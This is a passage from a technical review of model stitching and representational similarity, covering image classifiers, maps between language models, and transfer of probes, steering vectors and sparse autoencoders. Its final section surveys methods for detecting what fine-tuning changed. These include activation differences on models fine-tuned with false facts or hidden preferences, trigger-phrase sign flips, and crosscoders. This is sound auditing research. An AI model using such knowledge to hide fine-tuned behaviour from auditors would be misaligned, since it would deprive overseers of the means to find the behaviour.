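Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, worked out what a perfect stitch does prove. Let *Z*₁ be the sender's activation, *Z*₂ the receiver's and *Y* the correct label. Suppose the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of *Z*₂, and the stitching layer can be any function. The stitched model can then match the receiver's loss exactly when

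$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

This means that once we know the sender's activation, the receiver's activation gives no further information about the label. Random clusters meet this condition because each cluster identifies its class. The colour network also meets it when colours and digits always match. The theorem doesn't depend on which properties of the image the label information came from, so it is compatible with all the counterexamples.

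The condition also covers only one direction of stitching. Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching both ways and keeping the lower score. In their 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, the scores for the two directions often differed considerably. But stitching both ways does not reveal the difference between the colour network and the digit network. With the digit network as the sender and the colour network as the receiver, the stitched model scores 100%, the same as the colour network by itself.

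A more detailed task is a stricter test. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations hold the same information about a detailed label, they also hold the same information about any coarser label derived from it. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, networks almost always looked at least as similar on the groups as on the classes. For the coloured digits, one could randomise the backgrounds and ask for both the colour and the digit. A sender that had discarded shape would then fail.

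### How far the counterexamples reach

Bansal and colleagues trained and tested their stitching layers on the receiver's own task. Smith and colleagues deliberately did not do this in their experiments with plain patches, random clusters, birdsong and shifted labels, to make sure no digit information could leak through the sender. Their experiments therefore don't directly refute any of Bansal and colleagues' results. They show that a stitching layer and a receiver together can act as "a complex but fixed probe" for any well-separated classes.

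The experiment with matching colours and digits is closer to the original setting, since both networks do well on the images used for stitching, but the leak remains possible. In 2026, Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a test that largely avoids both problems. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. The sender scored barely above chance on photographs without the pixel, so it had learned little else. The receiver was an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which does about equally well with or without the pixel. When they stitched the two using photographs with the pixel, the networks looked highly similar at deep layers under every training objective, including direct matching.

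Together, these results are convincing for late cuts, where a successful stitch shows that the sender separates the classes but is not evidence that the two networks use the same cues.

### Does a negative penalty mean a better representation?

Bansal and colleagues read a negative stitching penalty as a sign that the sender's layers are better than the receiver's. Smith and colleagues challenge this by stitching the patch and digit networks in both directions. The digit network's accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.9% when the patch network was the sender, and the patch network's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 98.5% when the digit network was the sender. Under Bansal and colleagues' interpretation, these results suggest that each network is better than the other.

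The contradiction seems to come mostly from comparing each stitched model with an intact receiver that was not adapted to the images. The patch network had never been trained on digits, and the digit network had never been trained on images whose colours matched the digits. Training a stitching layer on the new images can adapt either network to them. When Smith and colleagues stitched the digit network to itself, its accuracy rose to 99.5%, so the patch network could account for only 0.4 points of the first gain.

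This weakens the general rule more than it weakens Bansal and colleagues' experiment on training data, which included a sender trained on as many images as the receiver.

### What a failed stitch shows

A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have failed to find a map that works. In one case where random clusters stitched poorly into a VGG19, restarting from different initial weights gave accuracies from 40% to 80%. Starting from the least-squares solution, as Csiszárik and colleagues did, makes such failures less likely.

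Whether a stitch counts as successful can also depend on the baseline. Smith and colleagues compared stitches from the Stylized-ImageNet network into the ImageNet network with the receiver's 76.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs, which they chose because it was the harder baseline to beat. The best stitch reached 49.2%. But the stitched model was classifying stylized images, on which the sender itself scores only 56.2% and the receiver 7.2%. Every cut succeeds if the baseline is 7.2% instead.

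If stitching fails from several starting points, and the receiver stitches well to itself, then probably no map in the chosen family works. The sender may still hold the information in a form that only a nonlinear map could extract. If even a flexible probe on the sender cannot recover the label, the information is probably missing.

Smith and colleagues go further and argue that stitching supports no meaningful conclusion in either direction. That seems too strong, because their own random clusters failed at the first two ImageNet cuts. If a real sender succeeds at a cut where random clusters fail, separability alone does not explain the success. Untrained senders often succeed at early cuts, though, so the most informative cuts are those where both random clusters and untrained senders fail.

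### Controls for false success

Random clusters make a useful control if they resemble the sender's activations. They should have the same number of classes and about the same spread relative to the distance between centres, since the clusters Smith and colleagues used were probably tighter than those of most real networks. If the stitched model does equally well with these clusters, its success with the real sender could come from separability alone.

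Another control is to permute the class labels, train a new stitching layer and compare the accuracies. If the stitched model learns the permuted labels as easily as the correct ones, the stitching layer can map any class's cluster to any label. Much higher accuracy with the correct labels would suggest that the receiver's processing suits the sender's classes in particular. In the greyscale-digit network, all nine possible label shifts gave similar results, with lower accuracy at early cuts than at late ones.

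Neither control shows which cue the stitched model uses. Testing that requires inputs on which the cues conflict, such as a 7 on the background colour that normally goes with a 3. If the stitched model predicts 3, it is using the colour. Athanasiadis and colleagues used such conflicts to measure how far a stitching layer relies on coloured pixels that neither network has seen before. They trained the layer on images marked with these pixels, then moved the marks to the wrong classes, and the stitched model's agreement with the receiver's normal predictions dropped.

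The same idea can test comparison methods. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) trained groups of networks on data with artificial shortcuts that revealed the label to a different degree for each group. They recorded the networks' activations on test data with random shortcuts and checked whether each of 24 similarity measures rated networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. Stitching was not among the 24. The table gives three measures' scores for one network and dataset of each kind, where 1 means perfect separation of the groups.

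| Measure | ResNet-18, photographs | BERT, film reviews | GraphSAGE, graph data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Regression can therefore detect that image networks rely on different cues, if the test data separate those cues. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on BERT, so this result may not hold for language models. The tests also covered only the last hidden layer, and Klabunde and colleagues caution that they could not fully control what each network learned.

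Fitting the stitching layer without labels is a further safeguard. Balogh and Jelasity favour direct matching as a compromise between structural and functional comparison. But direct matching can still benefit from class information, because the receiver's activations depend on the class. A sender that represents only the class can at best predict the receiver's average activation for that class. If differences between classes account for 80% of the variance in the receiver's activations, this sender gets an R² of 0.8 without sharing anything else. Subtracting each class's mean from both networks' activations before fitting removes this effect. The resulting R² measures what the networks share within a class, such as the slant of a digit or the pose of an animal.

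The inputs also have to be the same for both networks. Smith and colleagues joined the encoder of an autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing to the decoder of one trained on digits. They fitted the stitching layer without class labels by pairing clothing activations with the closest digit activations, and the stitched network turned pictures of clothes into recognisable digits.

Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter test that checks whether the two networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activation at the cut is almost the same as for the original. A receiver that relies on other cues may still respond to the two images very differently. They train the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's response to the new images, then test it on ordinary ones. Training on the correct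 labels would not work, because each new image keeps the original's label however the receiver responds to it.

With this method, the measured similarity between the pixel-trained sender and the ordinary receiver quickly fell to chance at deeper cuts. Reliance on the unfamiliar pixels also shrank, often to nearly zero. But similarity also fell somewhat for ordinary networks that differed only in random seed. Part of that drop may come from odd images that no camera would produce, since two networks can disagree on these while agreeing on real photographs.

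## Mapping and stitching between different language models

Stitching can falsely succeed between classifiers whose activations form a separate cluster for each class, because the stitching layer can send each cluster to an arbitrary target. This is less likely with language models, which choose among far more tokens than their activations have dimensions, so the layer cannot do this for every token. The risk is also lower in most of the studies below because they fit one model's activations to the other's instead of training the layer on the task.

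### Pairing tokens, layers and widths

Pairing two language models' activations token by token is easy only if both models split text the same way. Different model families usually have different tokenisers, the components that split the text, so "unbelievable" might be one token in one model and three in another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, pair each token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later. The second model's activation may therefore reflect a few characters that the first model has not processed yet. A simpler option is to use only the last token of each text, by which point both models have processed the whole text.

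Residual streams also differ in width. A rectangular matrix can connect them, but a linear map into a wider stream reaches only a subspace of it, and a map into a narrower one discards some directions. To choose which layers to connect, researchers either pick the pair with the highest similarity score or match relative depth, such as three-quarters of the way through each model. None of these problems arise when mapping between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

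The usual score for a stitched language model is its next-token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A stitching penalty of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 10%.

### Paired maps within a model family

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined models of different sizes from the same family, which share a tokeniser and training data. For each pair they trained two affine maps together: *U* maps up from the small model's residual stream to the large model's, and *D* maps down. If *a* and *b* are the small and large models' activations for the same token, the training loss is

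$$\lVert U(a)-b\rVert^2+\lVert D(b)-a\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert D(U(a))-a\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert U(D(b))-b\rVert^2,$$

with each squared error averaged over the coordinates. The terms without α are direct matching in the two directions, and the terms with α push the maps to invert each other. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and chose 1. They trained the maps on 180,000 web texts, leaving out special tokens. They picked a layer in the small model and joined it to the large model's layer with the highest average CCA correlation, computed after removing directions of low variance.

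The table gives the next-token losses. "Small into large" means the small model's early layers followed by the large model's late layers. The round trips map a model's activations into the other model's space and straight back.

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Small, round trip | Large, round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
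| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium has a loss of 3.08, compared with 2.77 for intact GPT-2 medium. This is almost the same as the loss of GPT-2 small alone, so the better late layers brought no benefit. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. The 2B Gemma model stitched into the 9B model does worse, with a loss penalty of 0.92. The correct token is about 2.5 times less likely than in the intact 9B model, and the stitched model is also much worse than the 2B model alone. Stitching the 9B model into the 2B model works better, with a penalty of 0.21.

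Feeding a better model's activations into a smaller, weaker model never improved the smaller model here, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi saw an improvement when they stitched VGG16 into AlexNet. The difference may come from the training objective. Lenc and Vedaldi trained their stitching layer on the task, while the maps here were fitted to reproduce the smaller model's activations, so a perfect fit would give exactly the smaller model's loss.

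### How much of the limit is width?

GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium's have 1,024, so the matrix in *U* has rank at most 768 and its outputs lie in a 768-dimensional subspace of the larger space. Any information that GPT-2 medium's late layers need from outside this subspace is missing.

A round trip maps GPT-2 medium's activations down and back up. They end in the same slice, because *U* is the last map applied, yet the loss is only 2.81, or 0.04 above normal. The slice therefore contains activations that work almost as well as the originals, and width accounts for at most 0.04 of the 0.31 penalty. For Gemma, width accounts for at most 0.30 of 0.92. Most of the penalty must arise because the map does not send the small model's activations to the right points in the slice. The small model may lack the information at that layer or encode it in a form that a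 linear map cannot convert. The map may also poorly fit a low-variance direction that the receiving model needs.

### Two rules for moving a direction

A fitted map can also carry a single direction from one model to another, but steering vectors and probes need different rules. Write activations as column vectors, and suppose that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c.$$

A steering vector δ is a displacement, which changes model A's activation from *h*<sub>A</sub> to *h*<sub>A</sub> + δ. The corresponding change in B is

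$$\big(M(h_A+\delta)+b\big)-\big(Mh_A+b\big)=M\delta,$$

so a steering vector goes through the forward map, without the constant.

A linear probe *w* gives each activation a score, *w*ᵀ*h*<sub>A</sub>. To compute that score from B's activation, substitute the reverse map:

$$w^{\top}h_A \approx w^{\top}(Nh_B+c)=(N^{\top}w)^{\top}h_B+w^{\top}c.$$

A probe therefore goes through the transpose of the reverse map. The last term shifts all scores equally and does not affect their order.

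In the earlier two-neuron example, network B doubles A's first coordinate and halves its second. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2). For the activation (3, 4), A's probe gives 7. B's activation is (6, 2), and the correctly moved probe gives 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 7. Moving the probe by the steering rule would give 2 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 13. If the map is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose, so the two rules give the same result.

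### What moved well within a family

Moving a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the small model to the large one requires both rules. The encoder detects each feature with one direction, which works like a probe, and the decoder writes each feature back with another, which works like a steering vector. Applying the probe rule to the encoder directions and the steering vector rule to the decoder directions, and adjusting the constants, gives exactly the same output as mapping the large model's activation down, running the small model's SAE and mapping the result up.

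The moved SAEs were poor replacements for trained ones. They left 42% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 9B, up from 21% in Gemma 2B, and 39% in GPT-2 medium, up from 11% in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to rank, since a moved SAE can detect and write features only within a subspace with as many dimensions as the small model's representations.

However, the moved SAEs were good starting points for training. Explaining about 90% of the variance in Pythia 160M took 30% to 50% less computation when training started from a moved SAE than when it started from random weights. That figure includes the computation for training the maps, which was about 1% of a full SAE run. It excludes the computation for training the small model's SAE, so the saving applies to researchers who want SAEs for both models anyway. In the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted, reconstruction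 error fell more slowly from the moved start, so the advantage probably shrinks with longer training.

To see which features transferred poorly, Chen and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's features into structural and semantic ones. Another language model rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their content, and features active on every version counted as structural. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, while a feature for food would be semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either well or poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models mostly use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings.

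A probe trained on Pythia 70M's full activations and transferred to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Transferred probes that used only a few SAE features did worse, particularly at recognising code and languages, until they were retrained on the larger model.

Steering worked well only for some target languages. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma 2 respond in another language and moved them between the 2B and 9B models. The table gives the percentage of responses in the target language for six of the 20 languages.

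| Language | 9B with 2B's vector | 9B with its own | 2B with 9B's vector | 2B with its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83 | 85 | 79 | 81 |
| Spanish | 69 | 80 | 69 | 74 |
| French | 69 | 9 | 77 | 83 |
| Swedish | 31 | 79 | 48 | 69 |
| Greek | 4 | 87 | 48 | 85 |
| Czech | 0 | 55 | 2 | 42 |

The transferred vectors worked better for languages that were more common in the web text used to fit the maps. The maps may have had too little data along the directions for Greek and Czech. In the French row, the 9B model's own vector hardly worked, so beating it is not evidence of a good transfer. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed the same pattern.

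Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors just after chat markers, which were absent from the data used to fit the maps.

### A map from the output embeddings

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between language models. They used least squares to fit a map from one model's output embeddings to another's, which required no recorded activations, and then applied the map to steering vectors from hidden layers. A token's output embedding is the vector whose dot product with the final activation gives that token's score. The method needs a shared tokeniser, or at least many shared tokens.

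Lee and colleagues explain the transfer of steering vectors between models by noting that the vectors often point towards the output embeddings of related words. The residual stream carries forward whatever is added to it, so a vector added at an early layer can still affect the final scores of those words. For behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, vectors from Llama 3's 1B and 3B models usually affected the 8B model in much the same way as its own vectors. Vectors moved between sizes of GPT-2 also reduced toxic text about as well as the receiving model's own vectors in most cases. The output embeddings of different sizes of Gemma 2 had much less in common, and Lee and colleagues did not test steering on those models.

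According to the two rules, this method should not work in general. An output embedding is a probe because it scores activations, so a map fitted to output embeddings is the right kind of map for probes. Applying that map to steering vectors is justified only if the models' coordinates differ by roughly a rotation, perhaps with uniform scaling, so the method's success is indirect evidence that they do.

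### Reading a concept and changing it across families

The direction that best detects a concept in one model may not be the best one for steering it. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, and compared a family of directions

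$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. A small λ gives a direction along which the two groups overlap little. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of Δμ, which is often used as a steering vector.

Within each model, probing worked best at a small λ, where a random example with the concept scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probing direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect when both changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

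Sadeghi and Becker then moved probes and mean differences between model families, using a separate rule for each and ridge regression maps fitted on neutral text near the middle of each model. They tested two concepts on six ordered pairs of models, for a total of 12 cases. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The moved mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the receiving model's own mean differences, and this percentage was lower than the corresponding probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

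So the models seem more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is not strong. The receivers' own probes were close to perfect, which makes differences between good probes look small. On a scale without this ceiling, the moved probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine cases. Under criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The maps also fit the texts about the concepts less well (R² of 0.13 to 0.47) than neutral text (0.48 to 0.70). Errors in the maps may cause some of the steering loss, because a probe needs the map to preserve only one weighted sum, whereas errors in any direction can spoil a steering vector.

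### Do linear maps work only near the output?

Gorbett and Jana reached a more pessimistic conclusion about maps between model families. They mapped the final activation of one model (the sender) into the space of another (the receiver), then passed it to the receiver's output head, the matrix of output embeddings that produces token scores. They ran none of the receiver's other layers, so the test measures how well the receiver's head can express the sender's predictions.

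Stitching worked very well for some pairs of models. Qwen2.5 7B answered 70% of 100 multiple-choice exam questions correctly on its own and 68% through the head of Llama 3 8B, which scored 58% alone. Llama scored 48% through Qwen's head. Language models also rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10. The best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models on their own.

Across 23 pairs of larger models, these ratings correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenisers split the same text into the same tokens. A shared tokeniser was not enough for small senders. Llama 3.2 1B has the same tokeniser as Llama 3 8B but scored only 1.8 through its head. Tokenisers also cannot explain differences between directions, such as Mistral Nemo into Qwen2.5 14B scoring 4.1 and the reverse scoring 1.9. In all the larger pairs with very different tokenisers, the receiver was a Gemma model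 or Mistral 7B, so some other property of those models might contribute to the correlation.

Gorbett and Jana repeated the exam test with activations from earlier layers of Qwen and Llama. Accuracy was 0% in both directions at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the models, and rose to 70% and 58% only at the end. They conclude that models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers, and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning.

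Results from middle layers contradict this. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined Pythia 6.9B, a transformer, to RWKV 7B, a recurrent model that summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. The two models share a tokeniser, a width of 4,096, a depth of 32 layers and much of their training data. The paper compared an affine map, fitted by ridge regression, with a nonlinear adapter trained to place both models' activations in one shared space. As a control, it fed Pythia's early layers straight into Pythia's own output head. The table gives accuracy on school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%, Pythia alone 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%.

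| Pythia layers run first | Affine map, then RWKV's later layers | Adapter, then RWKV's later layers | Straight to Pythia's own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 26.8 |
| 9 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 29.7 |
| 17 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 40.6 |
| 25 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 57.5 |

The last column suggests why Gorbett and Jana's attempt failed. They generated answers "through the target LM head", apparently without running the receiver's remaining layers. Pythia's head works poorly even on Pythia's own early activations, because the later layers have not yet turned them into predictions. A failure at the head therefore does not show that the middle layers are linearly incompatible. Sadeghi and Becker's probes, which transferred between the middle layers of a Llama and a Qwen model, support this interpretation.

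The two studies most likely conflict because they scored the middle layers differently. The training objective cannot explain the conflict, because both studies fitted their affine maps to activations by ridge regression. The pairs of models also differ, so stitching Qwen and Llama at a middle layer and running the receiving model's remaining layers would determine the cause.

A linear map was not always enough, though. With RWKV as the sender, the affine map reached only 35% to 43% accuracy, while the adapter reached 47% to 60%. Across the four cuts in this direction, the adapter's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 47.0% while its R² stayed between 0.55 and 0.58, so R² was a poor predictor of how well the stitched model worked. CKA was worse, averaging 0.05 between layers in the same position, which would suggest that the models have almost nothing in common.

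### Maps fitted on one kind of text

Kotama and colleagues trained the adapter only on instructions and responses. With five Pythia layers feeding into RWKV, the stitched model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 3.9 on this kind of text, close to RWKV's 3.4. On Wikipedia articles, it was 45.0, compared with 11.3 for RWKV. An affine map fitted on other Wikipedia text reduced the stitched model's perplexity to 21.7, so about two-thirds of the increase over RWKV came from not training the adapter on that kind of text.

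In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) claim that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces. They fitted ridge regression maps from five larger "teacher" models to four smaller "student" models, using the last token of each question. For the layer three-quarters of the way through each model, the average R² was 0.34 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.26 on arithmetic problems. When they applied maps fitted on one kind of question to the other, the average R² fell to −3.83 on arithmetic and −1.73 on misconceptions.

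These scores do not show that the subspaces are perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues fitted each transferred map on only 200 questions, although the activations have thousands of dimensions. A difference in mean activation could also produce most of the drop. If a map predicts the misconception questions' mean for every arithmetic problem, R² equals −d²/σ², where d is the distance between the two domains' means and σ² is the variance among arithmetic problems. That variance may be small, because every activation comes from the end of the same prompt template. Subtracting each domain's mean before scoring would show whether the directions fail to transfer.

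Other maps lost accuracy on new text without failing completely. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between text-embedding models on film reviews and Wikipedia, then used the receiver's classifier to sort news stories into four topics. Accuracy was 71% to 86%, compared with 92% to 93% for the receiver's own activations. On a dataset with 14 categories, accuracy fell further, from 99% to between 54% and 80%, but adding 128 examples from the task to the fitting data raised it to at least 94%. Sadeghi and Becker's maps also kept a positive R² on texts about their concepts. The map between two models seems to be partly general, but it needs fitting data similar to the text researchers will use it on.

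Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct students' mistakes by mixing a translated teacher activation into the student's own. This fixed 14% to 50% of the misconception questions that only the teacher had answered correctly, depending on the pair. The correlation between R² and the correction rate was only −0.07. Each rate is the best of 128 combinations of layers and mixing strengths, chosen on the same questions, so it is probably too high. Some answers also change under almost any perturbation. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown", random directions corrected about as many nearly right answers as the intended direction.

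On arithmetic, mixing in the translated activation helped only when it made up a small share of the mixture. When its share was 80% or more, the average correction rate was zero, so the translation was too inaccurate to replace the student's activation.

### Is the map close to a rotation?

Armstrong and colleagues found that orthogonal Procrustes failed to align their models, with an average R² of −0.56 on misconceptions and −1.29 on arithmetic. They concluded that the models' spaces are compatible under affine maps but not rotations. Yet Murphy and Brostow found that a rotation between language model families preserved 92% of what the best linear map preserved.

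Part of this conflict comes from using R² as the measure. Suppose a rotation lines up every direction correctly, but the two models' activations along each direction have a correlation of only 0.4. Regression shrinks its predictions to allow for the mismatch and gets an R² of 0.4² = 0.16. A rotation cannot shrink its predictions, so if the variances are equal, its R² is 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. Murphy and Brostow rescaled every moved vector to a standard length before adding it, so this problem did not affect their test.

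A lack of shrinkage cannot explain a score as low as −1.29, because the formula gives at least −1 unless the correlation is negative. Armstrong and colleagues also appear to have fitted the rotation without a constant vector, so any difference between the models' mean activations would have counted as error.

Murphy and Brostow tested far more examples, but only directions that promote individual words. For 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted a rotation on the directions for 6,000 words and used it to move the directions for 300 other words into the receiving model. They then compared how steering with the moved direction and with the receiving model's own direction changed the scores of about 2,500 other words. The rank correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.78 halfway through the models and 0.72 near the end, compared with 0.85 and 0.78 for the best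 linear map. Maps fitted on activations instead gave similar results, 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map.

The same test shows that output embeddings are a convenient substitute for a layer's own representations in later layers, but a poor one in early layers. A linear map fitted to output embeddings scored 0.68 at both depths, but only 0.44 to 0.48 at 20% to 33% of the way through the model, where a rotation fitted at the layer itself scored about 0.85.

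A rotation fits worse than the best linear map mostly because it cannot stretch directions. When Murphy and Brostow rescaled each model's directions according to their variance before and after rotating, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost the same as for the best linear map. They note that normalisation fixes the angles within each model, because it allows the residual stream to be rotated but not stretched. This makes it meaningful to compare angles across models, but it does not explain why two separately trained models should have similar ones. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models learn the same relations among concepts, but they have not yet tested this.

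## Finding the directions and layers that fine-tuning changed

A fine-tuned model roughly keeps its base model's coordinates, so researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's, or join one model's early layers to the other's late layers without a stitching layer. These methods rarely work with separately trained networks, but here they help locate changes that an overall R² or CKA score averages out.

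### Subtracting the activations

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests how much simply subtracting activations can reveal about fine-tuning. The researchers studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to learn something narrow, such as a set of false facts about baking cakes or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning through each fine-tuned model and its original. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts.

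To interpret this average difference, they used it as a steering vector and also inserted it into a prompt that makes the model output the words closest to a given vector. For one cake model, the top words included "Culinary" and "masterful". For another model, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with access to these results did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

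Centring removes any shift that is the same for every input, so regression would miss it. The mean difference is therefore worth checking first.

The shift seems to be a form of overfitting to training examples that all share a subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed it, so a model without the shift may still have changed. The paper also warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as ordinary chat models.

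### Comparing one direction at a time

When the change varies from input to input, one can look for the directions in which it is largest:

1. Subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and compute the principal components of the difference. This needs no fitted map, so no map can absorb the change.
2. Fit a linear map from the base model's activations *Y* to the fine-tuned model's activations *X* on ordinary inputs. On held-out inputs, compute the residual *E* = *X* − *YM*, which is the part of *X* that the map fails to predict.
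3. Compute R² separately for each direction *w*, using centred activations:

$$R^2(w) = 1-\frac{\lVert Ew\rVert^2}{\lVert Xw\rVert^2}.$$

4. Compute the principal components of the residual, which are the directions with the most unexplained variance.
5. Rescale, so that directions with little variance can compete. This means searching for the directions with the highest ratio of unexplained variance to total variance. Adding a small constant ε to the total variance keeps directions that contain only noise from winning.
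6. Keep the map fixed and repeat steps 3 to 5 on inputs chosen to trigger the new behaviour.

Among thousands of directions, some will score badly by chance, so one should choose directions on one set of inputs and score them on another. One should also repeat the steps with the two models' roles swapped.

The earlier example of a change along one direction *u* shows why the rescaling matters. Suppose the fine-tuned model's activations have a variance of 9.99 along each of ten directions and 0.1 along *u*, where fine-tuning has replaced the old signal with an unrelated one. Suppose also that the map misses 2% of the variance along each of the ten large directions, and that another direction contains only a trace of rounding noise.

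| Direction | Variance | Unexplained variance | Ratio | Ratio with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten large ones | 9.99 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *u* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Rounding noise | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 |

The overall R² is 0.979. The principal components of the residual are little help in finding *u*, because it accounts for only 5% of the unexplained variance and ranks below all ten large directions. Dividing by the variance brings *u* to the top but ties it with the noise, and the small constant then ranks *u* above the noise.

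If *u* instead changes sign only when a certain phrase appears, step 6 finds it easily. On inputs with the phrase, the map predicts the wrong sign, so the unexplained variance along *u* is four times its variance, or 0.4. This is twice the unexplained variance along any other direction, so *u* is the first principal component of the residual even without rescaling. If the sign changes on every input, only the subtraction in step 1 reveals the change.

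None of these scores show whether the direction affects behaviour. To test that, one can replace the fine-tuned model's component along *u* with the base model's and see whether the old behaviour returns.

Step 6 also assumes that someone knows which inputs to try. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a method that searches for them automatically in image models. For each image, it ranks all the others by distance in each model, then looks for groups of images that are close together in one model and far apart in the other. The paper tests this on two checkpoints of a network trained to tell apart handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one with 94% accuracy and a later one with 98%. When features were extracted from each checkpoint separately, the images that most activated them looked the same for both checkpoints. The new method picked out digits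 that the weaker checkpoint grouped together and the stronger one separated.

### Crosscoders

Principal components are perpendicular by construction, while the features a model uses often overlap. A crosscoder looks for the features themselves. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. For each input *x*, it computes one list of feature strengths *f*ⱼ(*x*), most of them zero, and uses the same list to rebuild both models' activations:

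$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature has a separate direction *d*ⱼ in each model. If only the chat model uses a feature, the crosscoder has no need for a base direction, and its length should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the usual score:

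$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\big)}\right).$$

A score above 0.9 marks a feature as exclusive to the chat model, one below 0.1 as exclusive to the base model, and one between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. The score doesn't depend on where the two directions point. If fine-tuning flips the sign of *u*, a crosscoder can represent the change with two opposite directions of equal length, and the feature is then classified as shared. Because the two models have nearly the same coordinates, the angle between the two directions would reveal the flip.

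### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues found that many apparently chat-only features also exist in the base model. The cause is the penalty that keeps most features inactive. In the original design, called the L1 crosscoder, this penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

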